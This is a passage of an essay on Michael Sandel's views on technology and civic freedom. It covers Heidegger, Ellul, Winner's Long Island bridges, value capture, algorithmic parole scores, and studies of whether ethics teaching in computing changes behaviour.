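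At the other extreme, software could make voting unnecessary. Fulay and colleagues' model predicted people's positions from an interview with about 82% accuracy. A better model might predict every vote correctly, and a government could then save the cost of a referendum by announcing the predicted result. Every preference would have been counted, so it is hard to say what would be wrong with this on the consumerist idea of freedom. On the civic idea, the problem is that the citizens would not have decided anything. Sandel would probably add that a referendum is not much better if nobody has listened to anyone else.

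The Habermas Machine lies between these. Its users formed opinions, criticised drafts and could refuse to endorse the result, but they left the machine to work out what their opponents could accept. If people learn that skill the way they learn mathematics, hints may help them more than finished answers. A mediator could ask each member to write a statement that the other side might sign, and only then show its own draft. That would be slower, and some members would give up. But members who approved a finished draft without thinking about it would have about as little say in the decision as an official who accepts a recommendation with one click.

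## Can technology serve human purposes, or does it change them?

Sandel wants citizens to decide together what technology is for. But if their tools are changing what they want, they may approve purposes they would have rejected before using those tools.

The instrumental view holds that this worry is misplaced because tools are neutral and the people who use them supply the ends. A hammer can build a house or break a window, and we praise or blame the person holding it. According to *In and Out of Control*, a paper on the view's critics, instrumentalists believe we can evaluate only the ends to which people apply a technology. Louisiana's TIGER score seems to support their view, since the state first used it to assign prisoners to classes and later to deny them parole hearings.

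Sandel's own position is harder to place. Takahashi's *A Brave New World*, a 2019 article for Harvard Business School's student newspaper, quotes him as saying "Technology is a tool". But Sandel went on to ask how people can make tools serve the common good, "rather than to acquire a momentum of their own", which seems to grant technology a momentum that ordinary tools such as hammers lack. The main critics of the instrumental view disagree about where a technology's momentum might come from.

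### Everything as a resource

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger accepts that technology, even a jet aircraft, is a means to an end. He thinks this definition is correct but superficial, and that people who regard technology as neutral are the least able to see what it does to them.

Heidegger sees modern technology as a way in which the world appears to us, as "standing-reserve", a stock waiting to be used. A stretch of country becomes a coal district, and the Rhine becomes a supplier of water power. Even as a river in a landscape, he says, the Rhine is on call for the holiday industry's tour groups. People can come to look like stock as well, as when managers speak of "human resources" or a clinic's supply of patients. He calls this way of seeing "Enframing". Because it isn't a machine, nobody can remove it by building better machines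 or using existing ones more kindly. A hospital that selects patients by predicted cost might have generous aims and still see each patient mainly as a future expense.

Heidegger contrasts the power station with the old windmill, which turns when the wind blows and stores nothing. But medieval millers dammed streams to store water, and farmers have long counted animals as stock. Heidegger's description of the windmill also leaves out who was allowed to own one. The monk Jocelin of Brakelond recorded in his chronicle that in about 1191 a churchman named Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds, in England, to grind his own corn. The abbot, who owned the competing mills, made him take it down, although Herbert protested that the wind should be free to everyone.

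Heidegger's account is also too general to help anyone choose one parole tool over another, since it covers power stations, mechanised farms and clinics alike. In *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek criticises Heidegger's tradition for claiming more authentic access to reality than science has, as though its own view did not depend on time and place. Heidegger did not think Enframing was "a fate that compels", and he believed that noticing it was the beginning of freedom, but he says much less about what to do next.

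### Technique

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose *La technique* also appeared in 1954, looked for the source of technology's momentum in society. *Technique and Control*, a study of his work, explains that by "technique" he meant every standardised, rational procedure for reaching a goal, including bureaucracies and habits of thought as well as machines. In his foreword to the 1964 English translation, *The Technological Society*, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that a civilisation built on technique seeks "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends".

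Ellul thought technique expands because each innovation causes problems that people solve with more technique. Suppose a benefits agency automates its claims. Fraud becomes easier, so the agency buys software to detect it. The software wrongly flags honest people, so the agency automates appeals, and then needs a system to audit the others. Each step is sensible, but nobody decided that software should run the agency. *In and Out of Control* points out that Ellul, unlike Heidegger, uses ordinary social causes to explain how technique displaces other values. That should make his theory easier to test.

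Ellul's concept of technique is difficult to test because it is so wide. According to The New Atlantis (2015), Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought it too broad when Ellul presented his argument. Other critics said that Ellul left people too little power to refuse. England did refuse in 2020, when it dropped its exam-grading model. A follower of Ellul could reply that it only replaced one standardised grade with another. *Technique and Control* makes this kind of reply about environmental campaigns, which oppose one technology by demanding regulation, planning and surveillance. But if every act of resistance counts as more technique, nothing could show that Ellul was wrong.

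Ellul rejected the charge of fatalism. He described freedom as "a prize continually to be won" and thought trends would become inevitable if people kept adapting to them without thinking. He is closer to Sandel here than his reputation suggests, though he offered no programme for winning that freedom.

### The bridges on Long Island

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner wrote about particular objects instead of technology as a whole. He conceded an "obvious wisdom" in the advice to look at the social system around a technology rather than the technology itself, but argued that some objects embody power. His most famous example was a set of about 200 low bridges that Robert Moses, New York's most powerful planner, built over the parkways of Long Island. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Winner wrote that Moses made them too low for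 buses, which would keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beach he had created.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, found that the story rested on two interviews that Caro conducted decades after the event. American parkways almost always banned buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted them even with higher bridges. People without cars could also reach Long Island's beaches by other routes. Joerges adds that the story changed as scholars repeated it. In 2020 Winner himself placed the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road.

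Thomas Campanella, a historian at Cornell University who had long doubted the story, measured the bridges. Braverman (2017) quotes his results in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*. The 20 original bridges on the first section of Moses's Southern State Parkway had an average clearance of 2.73 metres, compared with averages of 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on three other New York parkways of the 1920s. Campanella concluded that Sidney Shapiro, the engineer who had told Caro about Moses's motive, was probably right.

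The measurements show that the bridges were unusually low, but not why. Shapiro had told Caro that Moses built them low because he expected later politicians to let buses onto the parkways and knew that a law is easier to change than a bridge. This answers Joerges's point about the ban and makes the motive believable. The effect remains doubtful, because the law already kept buses off the parkways while the ban was in force.

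Winner (2020), in *The whale and the reactor*, suggests that whatever we think of the bridges, they can prompt us to look for other examples. That is reasonable, but an instrumentalist can accept the whole story, since Moses had a purpose and chose a means to it. The story also illustrates that the person who sets a technology's purpose need not be the person who uses it. The families driving to Jones Beach had no part in Moses's purpose, and most of them probably knew nothing about it.

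Winner makes the more ambitious claim that some technologies require a certain kind of society, whatever their makers intend. In Joerges's account, Winner holds that we cannot choose nuclear power and keep democratic forms of life. But France and Sweden have relied on reactors for decades and are still democracies. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a country that builds reactors accepts more guards, secrecy and central control, because reactors need all three.

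### What a scan does to a pregnancy

Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan, which lets doctors see a foetus in the womb. He argues that the scan also changes what parents see and which decisions they face.

At eleven weeks a foetus is about 8.5 centimetres long, but on the screen it can look as big as a newborn. The image shows it without the mother's body around it, so it looks like a separate person. Doctors also measure it for signs of disease, which makes it look like a patient. In the Netherlands, where Verbeek was writing, doctors offered one scan at 10 to 12 weeks and another at 20 weeks, and the law allowed abortion under certain conditions until the 24th week. A couple who only wanted to know the due date could therefore find themselves deciding whether to continue the pregnancy. Declining the scan didn't return them to the situation before scans existed, because where nearly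 everyone has one, declining is also a choice that others may call irresponsible.

Verbeek thinks the scan can encourage abortion by revealing a defect, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' attachment, so it does not determine what parents decide. His evidence that it changes their decisions is thin, since it includes a 2006 newspaper report that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for minor defects such as a harelip. The effects he describes also depend on the clinic's routine and on the law, because a scan would put parents in a different position in a country that banned abortion.

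Instrumentalists could answer that the scan simply gives parents information to use for purposes they already had. This fits parents who always wanted to avoid a serious disease, but it fits less well if a couple would never have thought of a cleft lip as a reason for anything until a doctor pointed to one on a screen. Similarly, an official who reads "moderate risk" before opening a prisoner's file may read everything in it as evidence about risk.

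Verbeek concludes that moral intentions belong to people and technologies together. This conclusion makes it harder to say who should answer for a decision, and his examples do not require it. We can accept that the scan shaped what the parents saw and still hold them, their doctors and the designers of the screening programme responsible for what each did.

### Sandel on mastery

Sandel had made a similar observation in his 2007 book *The Case Against Perfection*, which criticises the genetic enhancement of children. He wrote that parents can refuse prenatal testing but can't escape the burden of choice it creates. Enhancement would extend that burden. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short.

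Sandel's main objection to genetic enhancement concerns the attitude behind it, which he calls a drive to mastery. Parents who design a child treat her talents as their own achievement. Sandel thinks they would lose an appreciation of life as a gift, the recognition that our abilities are not wholly our own doing, and with it some of the humility that comes from not choosing their children. Successful people who believed they had earned everything, including their genes, would also see less reason to share with the unlucky. On his view, enhancement could work perfectly and still change how people value children and success.

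The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel that people who seek mastery usually want it to achieve some other good, such as a healthier child, and that a person's bad attitude need not make their choice wrong. Medicine also masters nature, and Sandel accepts it because it restores health. But a vaccine gives a healthy child a protection she wasn't born with, so the line between healing and enhancing is hard to draw. His argument works better as a warning about what a society may come to value than as a test of whether a particular use of technology is wrong.

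Sandel's warning has something in common with Heidegger's, since both concern a way of seeing that people bring to everything. But Sandel is more hopeful, because he thinks citizens can resist this way of seeing by arguing about ends. That commits him to a claim the instrumental view takes for granted, that people can step back from their tools and ask whether the tools still serve them.

### The app and the mother

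Sandel asks whom we would trust more to find our life partner, a dating app or our mother. His question tests whether a purpose stays the same when we have a better way to achieve it. The Harvard Gazette reported that, in the discussion afterwards, one student said trusting an AI matchmaker implies a belief that love is rational. Another asked, "What if there were data on millions of couples who worked out well?"

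The second student's question depends on what "worked out well" means. A company could count couples who are still together after ten years, but that would include some who stay together for the children or because they can't afford two homes, and leave out good marriages that ended early because one partner died. If the app became excellent at predicting which couples would last ten years, and people began to judge their own relationships by its score, their goal would have changed, and they might leave someone they loved over a low rating.

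An introduction need not have this effect. Many couples meet through an app and then fall in love much as other couples do, and for them the app was only a better way of finding people. A mother's advice can also distort the purpose, since she may be thinking of grandchildren or the neighbours. But her advice is easier to argue with, because she can say what she dislikes about a suitor, and her child knows her well enough to discount some of it. The purpose is most at risk when people use the score to decide what they want, rather than just to find someone.

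### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, uses the term for what happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning. His opening example is a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera because it did not involve enough steps for their Fitbits. Nguyen develops the idea in his 2026 book *The Score*, and Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes him extending it to people who join social media to make friends and become obsessed with numbers.

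Nguyen accepts that numbers can serve a person's own goals. Somebody who wants to feel fitter can count steps for a few months, ask whether she does feel fitter, and then change the target or drop it. She still judges the number by her own richer goal. A captured person judges her success by the number instead, sometimes without any change in what she says she values. An academic may sincerely describe his goal as understanding, yet judge each of his papers by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this "application capture".

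Warning people that a measure is crude doesn't reliably stop them from adopting it as a goal. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how crude the ranking was. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for higher rankings, although no reward depended on them. An official reminder that a risk score is only advice may have as little effect.

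Nguyen's main objection to value capture is that institutions choose measures that are easy to count the same way everywhere, whereas people do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives. He was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder rocks, and happy once he began looking for elegant movements instead. He concedes that capture has benefits, since many people buy a step counter because it motivates them, and he is undecided about whether capture damages their autonomy. In public decisions the benefits are larger than he allows. An official who adjusts her values to her own experience may treat two similar applicants differently, and a shared measure helps prevent this.

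Louisiana's parole system shows both the usefulness of the idea and its limits. Parole serves several goals, including public safety, rewarding prisoners who have changed, and returning people to their families. When the board freed Alonzo Allen despite his moderate score, it used the score in a controlled way, guided by these richer goals. The 2024 law that barred prisoners with his score from a hearing did not capture the board's members either, because it overruled them whatever they valued. Nguyen makes the same distinction about law schools, where the *US News & World Report* rankings forced administrators to change course but captured many applicants, who came to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake.

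If anyone in Louisiana has been captured, it is whoever now takes "ready for release" to mean a low score. Nobody has studied whether that has happened, but a simple way to look for it is to ask whether officials are satisfied with the reoffending rate alone. Suppose that a fifth of the 858 prisoners released in the two years before Governor Landry took office reoffended, and a tenth of the 185 released in the next two. The rate would have halved, from 20% to 10%, but the number of people who went home and stayed out of trouble would have fallen from about 686 to about 167. Officials with the richer goals in mind would want to know both figures.

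### Who chooses the direction?

In May 2026, Sandel applied his worry about momentum to the effect of AI on work. El País' *Michael J. Sandel reclama a la izquierda “poner en el centro la dignidad del trabajo”* reports that he called the replacement of human work by AI a "false necessity" and accused technology oligarchs of promoting the idea. He compared it with globalisation, which centre-right and centre-left politicians had presented as natural and beyond debate. They promised that the winners' gains would compensate the losers, which he says never happened.

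The comparison is fair in one respect, because governments signed the trade agreements and loosened the rules on finance, and could have chosen otherwise. AI is harder to control, because goods have to cross a border while anyone can download a capable model. Still, governments decide what employers may do with such a model, what to tax, and which systems to buy.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that societies choose the direction of technology and that new machines don't automatically benefit most people. In Britain's early textile mills, output rose sharply for decades while workers' pay hardly rose and their hours grew longer. Ordinary people shared in the gains later, after workers had organised and won political influence and newer industries had created new kinds of work. On this account, engineers can design machines to replace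 workers or to make them more useful, and the choice depends largely on who holds power and on their idea of progress.

Acemoglu told Fortune in August 2026 that "we need to redirect AI". According to *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he wants governments to support tools that make workers more effective, reconsider how taxes treat wages and capital gains, limit the dominance of big technology companies and give workers a stronger voice. He saw little evidence that AI was in wide use outside coding, so if he is right, there is still time to redirect it.

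Taxes can influence whether firms adopt a technology. Suppose a firm can pay a clerk $50,000 a year or rent software that does the same work for $56,000. If the government taxes employment at 25% and software at 5%, the clerk costs $62,500 and the software $58,800, so the firm replaces the clerk. If it taxes both at 15%, the clerk costs $57,500 and the software $64,400, so the clerk keeps the job. The software is equally capable in both cases. But if the software's price fell to $30,000, no modest change in tax would save the clerk's job, so taxes can steer the firm's choice only while the two costs are fairly close.

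Competition makes steering harder. A firm that keeps its clerks when software is cheaper may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even if both owners would rather employ people. Law schools faced the same pressure from rankings. A school that kept serving its local community, which the rankings didn't count, fell in them and quickly lost donations and applicants. Governments compete as well. Acemoglu said that a wealth tax works less efficiently in one city than nationwide, because places compete for wealthy residents, and Texas and Florida have gained from this. A state that taxed automation heavily could expect some employers to leave, and countries that fear falling behind a rival in AI reason the same way.

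Competition is the most plausible source of the momentum that troubles Sandel, because it requires neither a way of seeing nor a self-expanding system. It can lead everyone down a path that hardly anyone would have chosen, but it doesn't make that path necessary. In the 1820s, a mill owner who refused to employ small children was at a disadvantage. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, which removed much of the disadvantage because his competitors were bound too. Such rules are easiest to make inside one country. Many of the competitors in AI are in different countries, so although "false necessity" is accurate, the phrase makes the remedy sound easier than it is.

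### Whose purposes?

On the instrumental view, users supply the purposes that a technology serves. This is nearly adequate for a step counter, because the wearer bears most of the consequences. It is less convincing for a dating app. The user wants a partner, but the company earns money from people who keep searching and loses two customers when a happy couple delete the app. The company's purposes can influence the design without any deception if it keeps whatever features bring people back. The public has an interest too, because an app that matched people by income and education could, over time, lead to fewer families that cross those lines.

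In most delegated decisions, someone other than the user has the most at stake. Banks use credit scores, and prison services use risk scores. Calvin Alexander, who lost his parole hearing, never used the tool that ranked him. Even a neutral tool that served its user's purposes perfectly would not protect him if those purposes ignored him. So when people use an algorithm to make decisions about others, the users' purposes can't be the only ones that count, and the public should set the limits.

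But the public's purposes are not necessarily good. Louisiana's legislators were elected, and many voters may want a strict cut-off. Winner observes that over two centuries new technologies often increased the wealth and power of a few with little care for the common good. That is a reason to give the public more say, but a majority can neglect a prisoner as easily as a company can, so the people whose cases are being decided also need rights, such as a hearing and an appeal. Sandel would add that people form their purposes by arguing, as his idea of civic freedom requires, rather than having settled purposes that only need to be consulted.

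The excuse of competition is also weakest for public agencies. Parole boards and welfare offices do not compete for prisoners or claimants. Governments feel other pressures, above all to save money and to look tough or efficient, and they often buy their software from companies that do compete. But a government can seldom truthfully say it had no choice about letting an algorithm decide who goes free or who gets help, because it wrote the contract or passed the law and can change either.

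## Can education in technology ethics do what Sandel hopes?

A government can change a law that lets an algorithm decide who gets a parole hearing, but informed voters may need to press for the change. Sandel thinks universities should prepare people to do this. He has taught the ethics of technology at Harvard for years, and he argues that all students need to learn something about the subject.

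### The case for teaching it

Sandel's remarks to the Harvard Gazette in 2020 amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Big technology companies do not regulate themselves enough, governments do not regulate them adequately, and market forces will not put this right.
2. Citizens therefore have to decide what the regulations should be, and what role they want these companies to play in their lives.
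3. They can do this well only if they understand the technology and its ethical implications.
4. So higher education has to change on a large scale and reach all students, because some of them will run companies and all of them can act as citizens.

Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School disputed the starting point, saying that every business leader worries about what will be legally and ethically acceptable, and that regulators lack the expertise to oversee AI. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, thought regulators could acquire that expertise, and that the car safety agency, for example, could handle AI in cars. If Furman is right, governments could gain much of the missing expertise by hiring specialists, which is quicker than educating a generation. But Sandel would still want citizens, not specialists, to decide how much risk to accept for a useful product.

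Sandel's argument also depends on the unstated assumptions that teaching improves people's judgement, that they act on it afterwards, and that enough people are taught. Success means different things for his two audiences. An executive has to act on what she learned when it costs her company money, whereas a voter mainly has to form a considered opinion and use it, so a course could succeed with voters and fail with executives.

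### A thousand students in one hall

Sandel's course "Tech Ethics" began as "Ethics and Biotechnology", which he taught on and off for about ten years with Douglas Melton, a stem-cell scientist. At first it covered stem-cell research and genetic engineering, and they later added AI, robots and big data. Sandel told Takahashi that students had found designer babies fascinating but remote, but they dealt with technology companies every hour of the day. In 2019 he and Melton opened the course to all of Harvard's schools, because Sandel had come to see the subject as central to business, law, medicine and the other professions. They moved it to a new hall at the business school, across the river from the undergraduates, and more than 1,000 students came to the first class.

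According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard College Debuts Gen Ed* (2019), the readings combined accounts of controversies with works by philosophers whose principles might help resolve them. One question was whether algorithms could decide court cases better than juries. Every session included debate, which Sandel said would equip students to "reason together in public".

In debate, Sandel presses people much as he pressed the actor Michael B. Jordan over reviving dead film stars. At the same 2024 event, he asked whether it bothered the audience that AI had taken 40 years off the face of Harrison Ford, then 81, for an Indiana Jones film. Craig McFarland, an undergraduate, said it did, because it reinforced youth as the standard of beauty and made ageing seem wrong. Sandel asked whether a film-maker could use the same technology to make a young actor look old. Someone who objects only to treating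 youth as the standard of beauty should say yes. Anyone who still feels uneasy must have another objection to identify, perhaps that the face on the screen is no longer the actor's own.

This kind of questioning helps people discover what they think and why, though it does not tell them which reason is correct. It also works best when the person asking can hear the answer. Harvard Online's *Tech Ethics*, in which Sandel talks to Jordan and a panel of technology professionals, prompts learners to examine their own views, but Sandel can't press them on their answers because they take the course alone. It lasts two and a half hours, and learners must take it within 90 days of paying. Harvard was advertising the course in February 2026 and had earlier listed it among the first on Versity, a platform it launched with the entertainment company Endeavor.

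### Ethics inside computing courses

Harvard's second approach reaches the people who will build the technology. In 2017 the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded Embedded EthiCS, which sends philosophers into computer science courses, usually for one class a term. Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) describes a class on planning in AI where students discussed a San Francisco accident in which a self-driving car dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet while trying to pull over. They considered how to design and train a system for crashes that nobody can predict. In Harvard's large introductory course, students complete a problem set on recovering data and describe how the same technique might violate someone's privacy.

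Sandel's students choose to study ethics, whereas these students meet it while learning the technique that raises the problem, whether or not they are interested. David Malan, who teaches the introductory course, wants them to have thought about ethical questions before a manager asks them to build something doubtful. The format is also easy to copy. Harvard has helped Stanford, the University of Toronto and others start similar programmes. Since ChatGPT appeared, Harvard's computer scientists have asked for more classes than the philosophers can teach. Toronto's version grew in four years from 400 students to more than 8,000 course enrolments a year, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*.

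Students generally like these classes. In the pilot described in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), more than 80% of students in every course found the sessions interesting. But interest alone doesn't show that the programme will change how people build software, which is its aim. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports good results from a similar programme at Northeastern University, but acknowledges that the popularity of the approach had grown faster than the evidence for it.

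Diane Horton and her colleagues at the University of Toronto have done the most to collect that evidence, and the university's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three of their studies. In the first, first-year students were more interested in ethics and more confident about raising ethical problems after two classes on the subject. The second found that a few classes spread over a degree may be enough to sustain these attitudes, and that adding more did not necessarily help. In the third, students who had gone on to work placements reported that the classes had helped them handle ethical situations there. The third study comes closest to what Sandel needs, but it relies on the students' own accounts of their behaviour.

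Some students are less impressed. In *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a 2023 article for Harvard's student newspaper, Lattman describes a session that about 50 of nearly 200 enrolled students attended. The assignment asked what a software engineer who foresees that a design would cause harm should do. Lattman wrote that she would not choose that design, and felt that any decent person would say the same, but she still had no idea what to do if a manager insisted. Simmons told her that feedback had been extremely positive, and that the real test would be the work students did once they were in industry.

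### From knowing to doing

Lattman also suspects that ignorance is seldom the problem. In 2003 Mark Zuckerberg, then a Harvard student, made a website called Facemash that let students rank one another's looks. When they protested, he took it down and wrote that he had understood some parts were "a little sketchy", so a philosopher could have told him little that he did not already know.

Professional codes of ethics also try to improve conduct by reminding people of principles. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in the field. They gave 11 dilemmas to 63 students and 105 experienced developers, and asked about half of each group to follow the code. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of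 the 11 decisions. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only during emissions tests. Among the developers, 43% of those given the code chose to write software that would evade a test, compared with 38% of those not given it.

The students' answers to that dilemma were more encouraging. None of the 19 who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may respond better to the consequences of a real case than to a list of principles. This would favour teaching by cases, as both Sandel and Embedded EthiCS do. But students who follow such news may already have cared more about misconduct, and all the answers were about imaginary situations.

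*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) provides better evidence that a class can change real conduct. The researchers divided 1,332 students in California into two groups. For one week, one group read and discussed an argument against eating meat, and the other an argument for giving to charity. The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change, partly because his earlier research had found that professors of ethics behave no better than other professors.

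All the instructors of the meat classes were vegetarians, so students might have been following their example rather than the argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with instructors of varied diets and found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, though they had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught. The effect may not last. They describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues in which economics students who had learned about meat's effects on health and the climate bought less of it at first, but roughly returned to their old habits by the end of the year.

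Meat was also an unusually favourable topic. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues picked it because most philosophers who write about factory farming think eating less factory-farmed meat is better, so any effect should go in one direction. Sandel's questions, however, divide thoughtful people. If a debate about algorithms and juries made half the class more favourable to algorithms and half less so, the average view would not change, although many students might have thought harder. A student who decides against meat can also easily act on that decision at the next meal.

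Turning down a job is a much bigger sacrifice. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that required some teaching in ethics. They ranked pay first and ethics last among six considerations in choosing a job. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Some had applied to a company with a record of a problem they had said concerned them, such as privacy. After this conflict was pointed out in the survey, only 55% of them said they were less likely to apply there. The others often argued that somebody else would take the job, or that every large company does such things. One respondent would accept an internship from any employer, however unethical, to avoid becoming homeless.

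The survey is better evidence that awareness of a problem is not enough. It can't show that ethics teaching fails, because it had no comparison group without such teaching, the sample was small, and the respondents volunteered. Abdalla and colleagues also looked at ethics syllabuses from six of the universities and found only one that addressed students as future workers who would face choices of their own, so universities may have left out what their students most needed to learn.

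Ethics education also matters for Sandel's claim about market forces. The Gazette listed the demands of sought-after AI specialists among the pressures that restrain companies, so graduates with stronger scruples could in principle do some of a regulator's work. They have less power to do so when jobs are scarce.

One survey result supports Sandel's case for debate. Of the respondents, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but they thought only 1% of people in their field felt the same. Someone who believes nobody else cares has good reason to keep quiet. Students who argued with one another in class would probably find out how many of them were worried, which they could not learn from a code of ethics or a recorded lecture.

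### What citizens gain from discussion

The evidence is better for voters, and much of it comes from outside universities. Participants in deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in moderated small groups, and question experts. The organisers survey them before and after, and ask a control group the same questions.

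For a 2019 poll called "America in One Room", more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing five national issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants' views on policy moved closer together and that their hostility towards supporters of the other party fell sharply. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that the change in views did not last, but that participants remained more engaged in civic life. A year later they also voted differently from the control group, which a further analysis attributes to greater interest in politics.

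This pattern suits Sandel better than a lasting change of opinion would, since he wants citizens to take part in governing and does not expect them to agree. The experiment can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being chosen, flown to Dallas and treated as someone whose opinion matters. That may not matter for his purposes, because he thinks taking citizens seriously is part of educating them.

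In October 2025, Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on algorithms that make or shape decisions about people (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). If a weekend's preparation is enough for ordinary voters to form a considered view of such a law, Sandel has a weaker case that citizens' need to understand technology calls for a large reform of universities. A country could instead teach people about an issue when it has to decide it. Sandel could answer that a poll takes in a few hundred people and covers one question, while everyone else votes unprepared. The organisers also have to notice that there is a question to ask.

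Companies have started to use the same method. In November 2025 the Stanford laboratory held a forum for Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and others in which 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. One of the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* is how people should use these agents, which assumes that they should. The forum may well lead to better products, but Sandel wants citizens to decide what role technology companies play in their lives, and these companies were free to ignore the advice they asked for.

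### Does ethics teaching let companies off?

Critics of ethics teaching worry that it shifts responsibility from firms and lawmakers to individuals. If people blame a harmful product on an engineer's lack of training or on users' failure to think critically, they put less blame on the company that ordered it and the legislature that allowed it. The Volkswagen case lends this objection some support. McNamara and colleagues note that engineers there raised objections with their managers but did not take them to the authorities. Legal protection for whistleblowers would probably have helped more than further ethics teaching.

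Harvard's marketing of the online course also fits the objection. Harvard Online's email *Join actor Michael B. Jordan and Harvard Professor Michael Sandel* (2026) promises to turn everyday use of technology into "values-informed decisions", and the course is part of the series "Power Skills for Career Growth". A student could finish it without thinking about what the law should require.

Sandel wants education to support regulation, not replace it. He told the Gazette that there should be more self-regulation and more government regulation, and that business leaders cannot refuse responsibility for the harm AI does while also fighting oversight. He argues that citizens need education partly so that they can decide what the regulations should be.

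Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, helps to explain why people see ethics and regulation as rivals. He says that people discussing AI often reduce ethics to personal conduct, enforced only by conscience and public opinion, and he partly blames the influence of big technology companies. The researcher Kate Crawford has urged people to focus less on ethics and more on power. Tasioulas replies that she judges power by equality, justice and democracy, which are either ethical values or need ethical arguments to justify them. Whether to pass a law and how to enforce it are also ethical questions.

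The objection therefore applies to a class that asks only what an engineer should do, as Lattman's did. It applies less to a class that asks whether an algorithm should replace a jury, because no individual can settle that question alone. Even so, a legislature could use the promise of better-educated citizens as an excuse to delay. Most students from the 2019 class will not run companies for many years, and governments are choosing rules for AI now.

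Abdalla and colleagues think ethics education will have most effect when graduates have real alternatives to employers they object to. They suggest that universities support students who look for work in government or non-profit organisations, much as some law graduates can have their loans forgiven in return for public service. They also suggest that technology workers organise. These measures would supplement ethics classes by making it easier to act on what they teach.

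### Who gets taught

Most Americans have no four-year degree, as Sandel points out. A reform of higher education would therefore miss most of the citizens he wants to prepare, and a course at Harvard reaches a tiny and mostly fortunate minority. This matters less for future executives, many of whom will come from such universities. For citizens it is a serious gap, and the reform would give graduates still more influence over a debate that Sandel thinks they already dominate.

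Harvard Online says that tens of millions of people have viewed Sandel's online courses. He told Harvard Magazine, in *Harvard Professor Michael Sandel Wins Philosophy's Berggruen Prize*, that after he filmed "Justice", his course on moral philosophy, so many Harvard students had already watched it at school that he stopped teaching it in person for some years. But recordings can't give viewers practice in defending a view against someone who disagrees, which they need according to his theory of citizenship.

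Secondary schools could offer that practice to nearly everyone. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) reports on a course in which participants often said they had gained confidence and become more engaged with ethical questions. The researchers did not measure confidence or engagement before the course, so they cannot say how much the course changed either. A school system could find out by running the course in half its classes first and comparing the two halves a year later, as Jalil and his colleagues did in their study of lunches.

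Small discussion groups need skilled leaders, who are scarce, and researchers are testing whether software could replace them. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin and colleagues used an automated moderator with a larger group than usual and followed up with participants a year later, to see whether deliberation could spread beyond small samples of citizens. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which students learning to design products discuss ethical problems with one another and with several AI agents. The students' ethical reasoning improved in the short term, but the comparison was with ordinary lectures, so the system's novelty may explain some of the gain. Its designers warn against using agents as a lasting substitute for other students, and acknowledge that they had to choose which ethical perspectives the agents would represent. If a class used such a system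 to debate how much power AI companies should have, a model trained by one of those companies could be presenting both sides.
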